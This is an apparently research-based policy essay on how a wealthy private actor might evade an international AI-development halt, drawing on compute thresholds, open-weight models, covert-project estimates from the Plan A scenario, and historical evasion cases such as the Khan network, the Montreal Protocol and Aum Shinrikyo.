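Some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) examines an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Another researcher had argued that this estimate was about ten times too high. The study compared models trained with older and newer methods at several scales. Much of the gain came from replacing LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time, with Transformers, which process many words at once. That gain grows with the size of the run, so progress for small models was much slower than the earlier estimate implies. Combining several improvements also produced a smaller gain than multiplying their separate gains would.

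Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives a more recent example, reporting that DeepSeek-V3's final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, against 30.8 million on H100s for the largest Llama 3.1 model. But DeepSeek's most valuable innovations work best at large scale. Our founder could use such methods fully, because her 8,000 chips could supply 2.8 million chip-hours in about two weeks, whereas a group with 80 chips would need four years.

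Scale therefore protects a treaty better against small groups than against billionaires. Nobody knows how far the protection extends. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that compute requirements might fall faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21, but has too little data to test this and assumes the same rate at every scale.

### What happens to a fixed threshold

Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP to train with 2026 methods, and a treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a limit 100 times lower. If better methods cut the compute needed threefold each year, a developer could train the model within the limit after 4.2 years. If they cut it 1.5-fold each year, that would take 11.4 years. If the treaty banned only runs above 10^27 FLOP, it would permit the model from the start.

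To keep the same margin, the treaty's technical body would have to lower the threshold as fast as methods improved. If they improved threefold a year, a threshold that started at 10^24 would have to fall to 10^22 after 4.2 years, and one H100 could reach that in under ten months. Inspectors would then have to account for almost every advanced chip in private hands, and universities and ordinary companies would become possible violators.

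Compute thresholds in existing law are under pressure to rise rather than fall. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. Ansari notes that officials can change this number, that the Act gives no formula for doing so, and that one group of researchers has already recommended raising it to 10^26. Regulators want a higher number because ordinary models keep growing. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that the number of notable models above 10^26 FLOP would rise from 10 by 2026 to more than 200 by 2030. A halt would remove this reason for raising the threshold, but companies that want to keep training would still lobby against each reduction.

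### Starting from someone else's model

Starting from an existing model can reduce the compute a project needs by far more than any single year of algorithmic progress. Most of the compute in a typical final training run goes into pretraining, the long stage before post-training. An open-weight model already contains the results of pretraining and of the experiments behind it, so a project that downloads one can go straight to post-training. Often the model's developer has done much of the post-training too.

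DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 this way from its own V3, which accounted for most of the computing behind R1. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B exceeds the limit that MIRI's draft would set for new training runs, but anyone may already have a copy, and no treaty can recall those copies. For a project that starts with a downloaded model, the relevant limit is therefore MIRI's separate one of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, which costs at most a few million dollars to reach.

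Downloading a model does not take a project past the frontier. Our founder would still need new training data for the skills she wanted to add, people who could judge whether the training was working, and enough chips to run the model on practice tasks during training. If the abilities she wanted depended on a larger model, she would have to pretrain that model herself.

Open models are also some months behind the leading models. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, so the American lead over China is a rough guide to the gap. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique published in July 2026, put that lead at perhaps eight months, and the Institute for Progress put it at about six and a half. Neither estimate measures open-weight models directly. American companies also keep some of their best models unreleased, which would make the true gap longer.

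If a treaty halted frontier development but developers kept publishing open models, those models would catch up with the frontier within about a year. If the treaty also banned new open-weight releases, as the AI Futures Project proposes for advanced models, the best model available for download would be the best one released before the ban. The date of that ban may therefore affect a hidden project more than several years of algorithmic progress would.

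Stealing weights removes the lag. A thief who copied a laboratory's best unreleased model would have the results of its pretraining and latest post-training. The weights do not include the training data, the training code or the knowledge of what failed, so they would help a project use today's most advanced models more than build the next generation. AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* treats preventing weight theft as an open question. In its scenario, the two governments keep AI development paused until each is confident that it can protect its models, and the paper admits that the plan depends to some extent on such confidence being possible.

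Our founder might not need anyone to steal a model for her, because she owns an AI laboratory. The weights of its latest model would fit on a few storage drives. If she took a copy abroad before her home state had an inventory of such models, investigators might never learn that the copy existed. She would also bring the engineers who trained the model, and they would have much of the knowledge that the weights don't contain.

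### AI agents as researchers

Agents could speed up algorithmic progress. The 45-fold growth in code per engineer at Anthropic does not mean that research there is 45 times faster, because engineers must also choose experiments and wait for the results. But Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project expects full automation of AI research soon, with a median estimate of the end of 2028 in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise.

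The main fear is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve the methods for building AI, and the resulting better systems make further improvements faster. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so having few chips would slow a hidden project down. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that a developer with a tenth of the compute would go through an intelligence explosion six times more slowly, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times. It attributes most of the uncertainty to not knowing how fast software is improving today. Whitfill and colleagues assume that software improvements alone cannot drive an explosion, so their model is not evidence that such an explosion is impossible.

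Evasion also depends on whose AI agents a project can use. A member of the Plan A team argued in the discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that a secret project would struggle to use the best lawful AIs for its research because their operators would monitor customers' requests. That would leave it with open-weight agents running on its own chips.

### The Plan A estimate of a hidden project

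The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, calls for delaying superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). In its scenario, the United States and China locate the world's AI chips, move them into data centres that each side can audit, and raise the permitted level of AI ability together. *AI 2040: Plan A* therefore had to estimate what a government could achieve with the chips it hid.

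The plan's supplement on covert projects, as quoted by a reader under the AI Futures Project's post, estimates that China could keep between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% range) without the United States getting unambiguous evidence, if it began diverting chips a year before the deal and did it competently. The team's headline estimate is that governments could find 98.5% of chips, which leaves 1.5%, slightly above the top of that range. The same discussion gives a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone finds them.

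That cluster is enormous by most standards, but the team estimates that it has about a thirtieth of the compute the leading laboratories had before the deal. The team expects a long delay because of the rule about research speed. If each tenfold cut in compute makes an intelligence explosion six times slower, a thirtyfold cut makes it about fourteen times slower. An explosion that would have taken a leading laboratory one year would take the hidden project about fourteen. The team's range for the slowdown per tenfold cut is 3.5 to 8, which gives roughly six to twenty-two years.

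Astral Codex Ten, whose author helped write the scenario, reports the team's result as more than a decade. The team also puts the chance that a covert project reaches the level of top human experts undetected before 2040 at about 10%, and the chance that the deal collapses or badly weakens by then at about 50%. The team therefore considers open failure about five times as likely as successful cheating. It is not confident in either estimate, and the AI Futures Project says that many of its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain.

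### What changes for a private actor

The hidden project in Plan A belongs to a state, and a private one would have far less hardware. Our founder's 8,000 chips are about half of one per cent of the 1.5 million that China has in the model. If the rule about research speed held at this scale, her project would be nearly sixty times slower than the Chinese project, which is itself fourteen times slower than a leading laboratory. Nobody has tested the rule at such extremes, but an intelligence explosion on 8,000 chips looks very unlikely with anything like today's methods.

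She would also find it harder to keep going for so long. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought most AI chips break after about five years of use. If that is roughly right, a fourteen-year project has to replace its hardware twice. China could divert some chips from its factories, while a private buyer would have to approach suppliers that the treaty controls. The same commenter could not see who besides the United States and China could hide 100,000 chips.

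The comparison is less reassuring if a private project has a smaller aim. The Plan A model estimates when a cheat would gain a decisive advantage over a superpower. But a private project could break the treaty, and perhaps do great harm, by training one dangerous model with methods that others had already worked out. It could wait for the compute requirement to fall and would not need an intelligence explosion.

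Plan A also assumes that both leading powers take part and that the remaining countries follow. Under a partial agreement, a host state might let our founder work openly, so she would not be limited to chips that inspectors had missed. The model's 1.5% would then be a poor estimate of the compute she could use. If a Gulf state kept its data centres outside the treaty, we would have to count all the chips installed there.

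### Leaks, breakthroughs and legal chips

The estimate of more than a decade is sensitive to how many ideas reach the hidden project. Consider a project that has one-thirtieth of the compute the leading laboratories had before the deal, but receives every improvement that researchers make. If those improvements cut the compute needed for a training run threefold each year, the project could repeat the laboratories' pre-deal runs after about 3.1 years. If the same reduction took three years, it would need 9.3 years.

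Plan A would require companies to publish how they train their models, which in one sense makes leaks certain. It accepts this and tries to limit the damage by making progress come mainly from additional lawful compute, which a hidden project cannot copy. It also expects publication to discourage investment in new algorithms, because rivals would benefit at once. Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the plan, has conceded that regulation would have to account for most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress. A reader asked what would stop a secret project from rediscovering the methods that everyone else had agreed not to use. Under Plan A, such a project might not have to rediscover them, because researchers would publish their ideas before governments decided which to ban.

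A single breakthrough could matter more than a steady leak. In the scenario, a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 in continual learning, which would let an AI pick up new skills on the job from little data. The United States and China eventually ban it, partly because it would be "a huge gift" to covert projects. Some critics expect a more radical discovery, an algorithm so efficient that a superhuman AI could run on modest hardware. The Plan A team replies that sudden improvements at compute levels far below the frontier have been rare, and that people have long tried to copy the brain's design without success.

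This is a fair argument about the past, but its strength depends on who does the research. No period the team could use for its base rate resembles a decade in which very large numbers of expert-level AIs work on technical problems. The plan would direct those AIs away from dangerous research and monitor them, so the estimate depends as much on that supervision as on history.

Tom Davidson raises a different problem in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. The deal slows software but lets lawful compute grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster, one that began after the deal broke down in 2033 would run about 25 times faster than without the deal, and one that began in 2040 would run about 600 times faster. A year of progress could take two weeks in the first case and less than a day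 in the second. A commenter on LessWrong objected that some steps take a fixed time however many chips are available, because researchers must wait for one result before planning the next experiment. The 600-fold figure is therefore probably too high, but a much smaller speedup would still be dangerous.

Davidson's argument suggests that the risk from private actors lies in legal chips rather than hidden ones. He expects that during the 2030s more and more companies will acquire enough compute and software for an intelligence explosion. Such a company could obey every rule, wait for the deal to fail and then use its own data centres. If our founder thought the deal was likely to collapse, she would do better to stay at home and build lawfully than to hide 8,000 chips abroad.

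Davidson leans towards the reverse arrangement, in which governments freeze the amount of hardware and let software improve slowly. He concedes that this would help covert projects, because software, unlike chips, spreads. He suggests tightening security, favouring algorithms that work only at large scale, and designing software so closely around the lawful chips that it would run badly on older ones. The last two could work particularly well against a private actor, who would have neither the scale nor the new chips.

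### Restricting research as well as chips

Barnett's 36 innovations are the main reason to restrict research. If developers can find many improvements with a handful of chips, a limit on chips will not stop them. MIRI's draft therefore bans some research directly. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted to go further and forbid researchers from sharing any new discoveries, arguing that AI has advanced largely because laboratories shared their insights. For example, Google published the Transformer, and OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses on it.

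Another commenter objected that officials would regulate algorithms badly. He imagined a regulator with 200 staff trying to judge whether an Indian company's new training data had secretly made its model smarter, while also handling complaints about bias, persuasion and an ocean data centre's effect on fish. He doubted that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two, and thought that the companies most willing to bend the rules would gain. Halving the pace would still be useful, because the 100-fold reduction would take 8.4 years instead of 4.2.

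Séb Krier objects to the power such a system creates. He describes "a cadre of elites" deciding which research directions are permissible, and warns that governments could use the controls for other purposes. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* includes his criticism and replies that regulators would ban only the most obviously dangerous practices, and that anyone could examine the evidence because research would be public.

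Publishing research openly is the main alternative to keeping it secret. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* argues that publication would let people learn which methods are frightening and stop using them. Restrictions on speech would make it harder for outsiders to judge whether a company's safety claims are true. Secrecy could also fail between governments. If American and Chinese officials supervised each other's laboratories and one laboratory found an extremely efficient algorithm, both states would have it and could run it in secret.

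This last objection is much weaker for a private actor. A superpower can pay thousands of its own researchers to replace whatever others stop publishing, but our founder has perhaps 150 people and depends much more on outside research. The case for keeping the most dangerous methods unpublished is therefore stronger for a billionaire than for China, and the drafters of a treaty covering both have to choose between allowing public scrutiny and keeping ideas from small projects. Restricting only methods that sharply cut the compute needed for dangerous abilities would reduce scrutiny the least. But it would leave out many small improvements that add up, including better data, which can look like ordinary product work.

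### Will control of compute erode anyway?

Many supporters of compute limits accept that the limits will not work forever. Astral Codex Ten expects the agreement it defends to become impossible to verify once somebody can train a dangerous AI on a university laboratory's hardware, since anyone might then be hiding a few scattered machines. Stopping all improvement in chips and algorithms could require a general economic slowdown or measures that look authoritarian. Plan A therefore aims to finish its work within a decade or two.

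Ansari sees a similar risk that better algorithms could make secure compute counters inside chips less useful before they are ready. The counters would take between five and a half and eight years to develop and spread widely. If algorithms improved threefold a year over that period, the compute needed for a given ability would fall between 400-fold and 6,500-fold, and compute use would no longer distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary ones. At a third of that pace, the fall would be only about 7-fold to 19-fold, which a treaty could handle by lowering its compute threshold.

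*Can the U.S. and China deny AI* gives sceptics another argument. It models attacks on data centres and finds that even extensive destruction of American or Chinese compute would delay AI by only a few years, much less than the delay of more than a decade expected in Plan A for a hidden project. The situations differ, though, because a private actor facing an effective embargo cannot replace lost chips as a great power can.

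An embargo doesn't affect the chips the founder already owns, however, and she can do more with them after every published improvement. MIRI's draft sets no end date for its halt. If a safe method takes twenty years to find, even 1.5-fold progress a year would cut the compute needed more than 3,000-fold, and a run that today needs 8,000 chips for a year would need only three.

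## What happened when private actors evaded other partial agreements?

No AI treaty exists yet to evade, but private actors have evaded agreements on nuclear technology, ozone-depleting gases, chemical weapons, shipping and tax. These cases all differ from a halt on AI development, some of them greatly, but they are still the best evidence of how long evasion can last, who exposes it, and how far money can replace skill.

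### The Khan network

In the early 1970s the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and German consortium that enriches uranium in centrifuges. The same machines can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs. According to Breivik and Toft's *The A. Q. Khan network* (2007), he left for Pakistan at the end of 1975, apparently with centrifuge designs and a list of about a hundred suppliers. He built up Pakistan's enrichment programme with European components, and by the mid-1980s he was reportedly ordering twice as many components as Pakistan needed.

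Khan also began to sell centrifuges. Iran has admitted that it first bought them through an intermediary in 1987. North Korea and Libya were later customers, although North Korea denies it. Libya ordered 10,000 centrifuges, enough to make uranium for ten weapons a year, in a deal that American officials said earned Khan $100 million. Private firms did much of the work. Albright and Rietz, in *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case*, counted more than 50 key people, and the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) said in 2006 that its inspectors had traced 30 companies in 30 countries.

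Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the IAEA had no right to inspect its centrifuge plants. Most of the suppliers were in states that had joined. Those states' export laws covered complete centrifuges and major parts but few basic components. When two Dutch companies sold Pakistan 6,200 unfinished centrifuge tubes, the Dutch authorities could only ask them not to. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates export rules, also checked shipments to one another less strictly than shipments to outsiders, and Khan found suppliers in member states too. MIRI's draft contains a similar risk because it presumes approval for chip sales between parties, though it requires the treaty's technical body to track each sale.

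Some suppliers did not know what they were making. According to Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004), a factory near Kuala Lumpur with about 30 permanent staff made 14 types of component for the network in 2002 and 2003, and the staff believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry. No Malaysian law controlled the parts. The order was worth about 13 million ringgit, or $3.4 million at the time. Breivik and Toft give $13 million, apparently because they confused ringgit with dollars.

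Khan's sales lasted about sixteen years, but governments had suspected him for much longer. Dutch intelligence began watching him in the early 1970s, and American officials persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him in order to learn more. A Dutch court convicted him of espionage in his absence in 1983. The conviction was overturned two years later because he had never been properly served with the summons, and he kept visiting the Netherlands.

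Informants and one intercepted ship ended the business. In June 2003 the Tinners, a Swiss family of engineers who made centrifuge parts, signed a million-dollar contract with a CIA front company. Swiss judges later concluded that they had cooperated mainly out of fear and for money, when the network was failing to pay them. That October the authorities in an Italian port removed five containers of centrifuge parts from the *BBC China*, a ship bound for Libya. Libya then gave up its weapons programme and opened its records. The search in Italy had missed a crate, which the Libyans reported.

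Few members of the network were punished severely. Pakistan pardoned Khan within a day of his televised confession in February 2004 and would not let foreign investigators question him. By early 2007, prosecutors in eight countries had charged about fifteen people, and the longest sentence was a little over seven years. Intelligence agencies had evidence that they did not want to show in court. DW's *German on Trial for Role in Global Nuclear Mafia* describes how a 2006 case against the engineer Gotthard Lerch failed because the German government had withheld documents. A later court sentenced him to five and a half years. The Swiss government, under American pressure, secretly ordered the destruction of about 900,000 files on the Tinners. When the two Tinner sons were sentenced in 2012, they had already served their terms while awaiting trial.

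The exposure led to Security Council Resolution 1540 and to more cooperation in stopping suspicious cargoes. The US State Department's *Designation of A.Q. Khan and Associates for Proliferation Activities* (2009) added sanctions on thirteen people and three companies, five years after the confession. Malaysia did not adopt comprehensive export controls until 2010, and then mainly because the United States offered political and economic benefits. The delay mattered because illicit trade moves to the ports with the weakest controls. NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear security, found that traffickers used Malaysian ports more after Dubai tightened its rules. In July 2025 Malaysia applied the 2010 law to AI chips of American origin. The Star's *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips* (2025) reports that anyone exporting them or moving them through the country now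 needs a permit.

Pakistan gave Khan something close to what our founder would want from a host state. The government honoured him, let his laboratory import and export without customs checks, and later shielded him from foreign courts. It also insisted that he had acted privately. Breivik and Toft find that few experts believe this, which shows how hard it can be to tell a private actor from a state.

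But centrifuge parts are much easier to obtain than AI chips. Ordinary machine shops can make many of them, and Malaysian nuclear specialists who saw photographs of the seized parts could not say for certain what they were for. AI chips are easy to recognise and come from very few factories, so a coalition of supplier states would control hardware far better than the nuclear exporters did.

Knowledge is harder to control in AI than in nuclear weapons. Khan's customers received designs, some of them on a single disc, but still had to turn these into working machines. Libya never managed to, and *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2016) describes its programme as failing repeatedly over three decades. A copied AI model works as soon as someone loads it onto suitable chips. Our founder would also be building for herself, so there would be no customer who could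 change sides and hand over the records, as Libya did.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then used in refrigerators, aerosols and insulating foam, and other gases that destroy the ozone layer. At first, only 24 states and the European Community signed it, and its drafters planned for states that stayed out from the start. The current text of UNEP's *Article 4* required parties to stop importing the main CFCs from non-parties in 1990 and to stop exporting to them in 1993. Parties also had to ban listed products containing the gases, discourage exports of the technology for making them, and refuse new subsidies and credit for such exports.

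These rules were meant to persuade states to join and to stop factories from moving to those that did not. According to the policy analyst Duncan Brack, the negotiators later disagreed about which aim had mattered more. South Korea, which exported many electrical goods, joined in 1992, partly because it feared the trade bans. By 2009 every UN member had ratified the Protocol. The bans were only one reason for this, since from 1991 a fund paid for poorer countries' costs, and chemical companies soon had substitutes to sell.

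MIRI's draft follows the same approach. It has a presumption against selling chips to non-parties, and the version in If Anyone Builds It also reserves hardware that could lead to superintelligence for parties, under supervision. But the Protocol, unlike the draft, exempts non-parties from its trade bans if they have reported their data and the parties find that they keep to the limits. Taiwan, whose disputed status kept it from joining, observed the limits voluntarily to avoid the bans. A similar exemption in an AI treaty would let Taiwan, or a Gulf state that did not want to join, keep buying chips if it accepted the same inspections as the parties.

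The Protocol's drafters also considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with the gases. In 1993 the parties decided this was not feasible. An AI treaty would have the same difficulty with a medicine or software designed with a prohibited model, since the finished product might not show how it was made.

Smuggling began because the rules differed even among the treaty's parties. Rich countries had to stop producing CFCs for most uses by 1996, while developing countries had until 2010, and Russia missed its deadline. The United States also taxed the remaining legal supplies heavily, which made smuggling very profitable. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group in London, estimates that the illegal trade reached as much as 38,000 tonnes a year in the mid-1990s. Officials in Miami ranked CFCs second only to drugs by value among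 smuggled goods.

American agencies formed a joint task force in 1994, and chemical companies selling CFC substitutes pressed for prosecutions. A 1997 amendment to the Protocol required parties to license all CFC imports and exports. Donor governments also paid Russia to close its CFC factories, which it did by the end of 2000. For an AI treaty, the closest equivalent would be paying a chipmaker or cloud company in a reluctant state to stop serving prohibited projects. That would be far more expensive, because demand for CFCs was already falling, while demand for AI chips is growing.

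The best-known violation came later, in a state that had joined the treaty. Legal production of CFC-11, a gas used to make foam, had almost ended by 2010, so emissions should have fallen steadily as old foam and equipment decayed. In May 2018, Stephen Montzka of the US government's atmospheric agency and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that annual emissions had instead risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, since 2012. The only plausible explanation was undeclared new production.

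A year later, also in *Nature*, Matthew Rigby of Bristol University and his colleagues traced much of the gas to eastern China. They took gas measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan and used computer models to work out where the air in each reading had been. Emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This rise accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global increase. The scientists could not locate the rest because large parts of the world have no station nearby.

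Measurements could trace the emissions to a province but not to a factory. In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency contacted Chinese foam makers, and 18 companies in ten provinces admitted to using CFC-11. They used it mainly because it was cheaper and worked better than the alternatives. China increased its inspections and closed illegal plants. By 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level, so the violation had lasted roughly six years and ended within about a year of becoming public.

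An AI project emits nothing like CFC-11. Training uses electricity and produces heat, but so does any other computing, and a foreign laboratory couldn't identify the project from either. Inspectors would therefore lack the kind of evidence that CFC-11 investigators could gather without China's permission. They could still ask people in the industry, as the campaigners did. Foam makers talked because breaking the rule had become ordinary business. The staff of a secret laboratory would know not to talk, but suppliers and cloud salesmen might not realise they should keep quiet.

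Most companies also lost little by complying with the Protocol, and some made money, because the substitutes for what it banned did nearly the same job. An AI treaty would lack this advantage, because no permitted form of AI would give a company everything it expected from a prohibited one.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with about $1 billion in assets, is the clearest example of a rich private group trying to build forbidden weapons by itself. It had around 10,000 followers in Japan, including young graduates in chemistry, biology and medicine. According to published estimates, its chemical weapons programme cost about $30 million and involved about 80 people. Its biological programme was smaller. Today $30 million would more than cover an AI project at MIRI's threshold.

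The biological work failed completely. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Aum Shinrikyo* cites a count of at least nine attempted attacks, none of which worked. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, stresses that the work failed despite impressive resources, dedicated staff and strong motivation. The chemical programme succeeded only in part, since the cult planned to make the nerve agent sarin by the tonne and never came close. Members released sarin in the town of Matsumoto in June 1994, killing seven people and injuring over 500. In March 1995 they released it on the Tokyo subway. Zanders (2016), in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, gives the toll as thirteen dead and more than 5,500 injured.

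*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011) studied both programmes, partly through long interviews with cult members, some of them on death row. At its launch, Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, explained the difference (Global Security Newswire, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). He argued that a trained chemist can largely follow written instructions, but growing bacteria takes a practical feel that comes only from experience. The cult could buy equipment and property, but it could not quickly buy that experience.

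When Aum built its sarin plant, no Japanese law specifically banned making sarin. Japan had signed the Chemical Weapons Convention as soon as it opened for signature in 1993, but the treaty did not take effect until 1997. Other Japanese laws discouraged the police from interfering with religious organisations. The cult also tested sarin on sheep at a remote station it had bought in Western Australia.

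The police had several warnings. After the Matsumoto attack, they first suspected a local man who had reported it and whose wife was among the victims. Neighbours of the cult's compound near Mount Fuji complained of fumes in July 1994, and investigators later found traces of sarin by-products in the soil there. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline* records that newspapers linked the cult to Matsumoto, and that by March 1995 the police knew of its chemical weapons and were preparing raids. Aum's leader, Shoko Asahara, learned of the plans, and the cult attacked Tokyo two days before the planned raids.

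Investigators then learned almost everything within weeks. The Los Angeles Times (2001) reports that 2,500 officers searched the cult's sites, found ingredients for 6.5 tonnes of sarin and seized encrypted membership files. More than 300 members were in custody by early May. Japan banned sarin in April 1995 and loosened the limits on policing religious groups. A 1999 law allowed surveillance of groups that had committed mass murder. The Diplomat's *Cult Shadow Still Looms Over Japan* (2011) reports that twelve years later, nearly 300 agents were still searching 26 sites connected to the cult.

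Our founder could likewise start a run after her government signed a treaty but before it made the run a crime. Police might also hesitate to search a respected company, much as Japan's police hesitated to search a religious organisation.

But Aum is a poor guide to how hard the technical work would be. Governments and their contractors had most of the world's experience with chemical and biological weapons, so the cult had to start almost from nothing. In AI, private companies have the experience, and our founder already employs some of the people who have it. Her engineers would also learn faster from mistakes, because they could see within hours whether a training run was improving, while Aum's biologists could release a substance, see no effect and not know why.

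Outsiders noticed neither the failures nor the successes in both of Aum's programmes until people were hurt. Nobody outside the cult noticed most of its failed biological attacks. Failed training runs would be even harder to notice, so a laboratory could try many times before anyone had cause for alarm.

### Flags of convenience and tax havens

Some states make money by offering weak rules to foreigners. A ship's flag determines which country's safety, crew and tax rules apply to it. American owners began moving passenger ships to Panama's registry in 1922, partly to serve alcohol during Prohibition. Today Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register over two-fifths of the world's merchant fleet by carrying capacity. The law of the sea requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state but does not define the term, and a 1986 convention meant to define it has never taken effect.

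In 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a Liberian-registered tanker, broke up off Brittany and spilled over 200,000 tonnes of oil. European governments then stopped waiting for the countries that register ships to act. In 1982 fourteen of them signed the Paris Memorandum, under which each inspects foreign ships in its ports, wherever they are registered. Inspectors can hold a dangerous ship until the owner repairs it. Since 1999 the group has also published a ranking of countries by how often inspectors detain their ships, and it inspects ships from badly ranked countries more often.

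In the mid-1990s, about one in ten inspections under the Memorandum led to a detention, and by the late 2010s about one in thirty did. Newer ships account for some of the improvement, but the ranking also gave registries a reason to turn away bad owners, because a poor record delayed all their customers' ships in port. Liberia and the Marshall Islands, long regarded as lax, have been on the Memorandum's list of good performers for years.

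Inspections did not deal with ships that could avoid the inspecting ports. Since 2022, hundreds of old tankers with obscure owners have carried Russian oil despite Western sanctions, mostly to buyers in countries that do not enforce them. Some fly the flags of small registries that grew suddenly, and some claim flags they have no right to fly. Port inspections become much less effective when enough customers are outside the group.

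Tax havens sell secrecy in a similar way. In June 2000 the Financial Action Task Force, a group of governments that sets rules against money laundering, published a blacklist of 15 uncooperative countries and territories. Banks elsewhere became more suspicious of customers from those places, and by October 2006 every place on the list had changed its laws enough to be removed. The political scientist Julia Morse found that a later version of the list also led governments to pass laws against terrorist financing sooner.

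In 2009 the G20 threatened sanctions against tax havens that refused to sign agreements to share tax information, and havens signed more than 300 that year. The economists Niels Johannesen and Gabriel Zucman (2014) compared bank deposits before and after, and found that some depositors had moved their money from havens that signed many agreements to havens that signed few. Hardly any depositors had brought their money home, and the total held offshore stayed about the same.

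Later rules worked better because they covered nearly every haven and did not rely on requests. A 2010 American law threatened foreign banks with a 30% charge on many payments from the United States unless they reported their American customers. More than 100 jurisdictions have since agreed to exchange account information automatically every year. The EU Tax Observatory, a research centre in Paris, estimated in 2023 that offshore financial wealth still equalled about a tenth of world output, but that owners were hiding only about a quarter of it from tax authorities, down from nearly all of it about a decade earlier.

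Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants who wanted anonymous companies and sent over 7,400 emails to company-formation firms in 182 countries. Nearly half of the replies included no request for proper identification. Firms in the traditional tax havens followed the rules more often than those in rich countries, including the United States. Our founder might therefore find it easier to hide her ownership of a laboratory in a large state that has joined the treaty than on a small island known as a tax haven.

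A state that hosted prohibited AI would have a motive similar to a flag registry's, because it would collect fees and investment while other countries bore the risk. Party states could respond as the port states did, by penalising the host's other businesses for its laxity. For example, they could delay chip deliveries to every data centre in the country, not just the suspicious one. This pressure would work best on a country with many lawful customers to lose.

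The comparison with shipping and tax is weaker once a project has what it needs. A ship has to enter a port to earn money, and a fortune is of little use to its owner until some of it comes back through a bank. A laboratory that already has chips, power and staff can finish a training run without dealing with any state that has joined the treaty. It would be exposed again only when it needed spare parts or tried to sell something. Shipping and tax rules can also work despite a good deal of evasion, and a tax authority that still misses a quarter of offshore wealth has done well. An AI treaty may have failed if even one dangerous project escapes detection.

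### Money, skill and secrecy

The three clearest violations lasted for very different lengths of time, and governments took longest to act when the state involved was outside the agreement.

| Violation | Began | First public or official suspicion | Stopped | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan's sales | 1987 | Early 1970s, over his work in the Netherlands | 2003–2004 | Informants, a seized cargo and Libya's change of policy |
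| CFC-11 production | About 2012 | 2018 | 2018–2019 | Air measurements, undercover enquiries and Chinese inspections |
| Aum's sarin programme | 1993 | 1994 | 1995 | Police raids, after the Tokyo attack |

In these cases, secrecy failed before governments stopped the evasion. Western agencies knew a good deal about Khan long before they stopped him, and Japan's police were preparing to raid Aum when it attacked. The authorities lacked proof, legal power or the will to use them. China had all three by 2019, and it was enforcing a treaty it had joined. An AI project of 10^26 FLOP might need only a year of computing, so even a nine-month delay, like the one between Matsumoto and the Tokyo attack, could be too long. Governments would have to decide in advance how much evidence is enough to act on.

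Evaders who had money but lacked experience achieved less than they hoped. Libya tried for three decades to get a nuclear bomb and failed, and Aum's biologists never produced a working weapon. Where the skill was common, as in making foam, small companies broke the rules to save on materials. Frontier AI is unusual because the same private actors often have both the rare skill and the money, so our founder would start with an advantage that neither Libya nor Aum had.

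Some of the people paid to help also became informants. The Tinners received 25.6 million Swiss francs, most of it from Khan's network, and turned to the CIA when the payments became unreliable. A project built around a 10^26 FLOP run would cost at least seven times what Khan earned from the Libya deal, and many of the people it paid would have no loyalty to it. Rewards and immunity would appeal most to suppliers who had quarrelled with the founder or were still waiting to be paid.

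These cases are a biased sample, since each became known only when it failed or somebody eventually talked. Studies leave out smuggling networks that nobody has discovered, so the true odds of staying hidden are probably better than the table suggests, though nobody can say by how much. A small AI project that never released a model would be among the easiest to miss.

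## What could member states do about a project beyond their borders?

A member state's police cannot close a laboratory in a country that has not joined the treaty. Member states can persuade the host country to join, make the project expensive for its owner or the host country, or disable the hardware themselves. Persuasion costs least, and a host that joins is obliged to close the laboratory under its own law.

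### Why a state might stay out

MIRI's draft would reward members with supervised compute and help with monitoring costs. The earlier version on If Anyone Builds It splits the treaty body's budget among members using a scale derived from the UN's scale for dues, so a small state would pay little. But these rewards attract a state only if it can't get them more easily elsewhere. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) describes a China-backed body that recruits members by promising access and development and asks little of them. A government that can get compute that way has less reason to let inspectors in.

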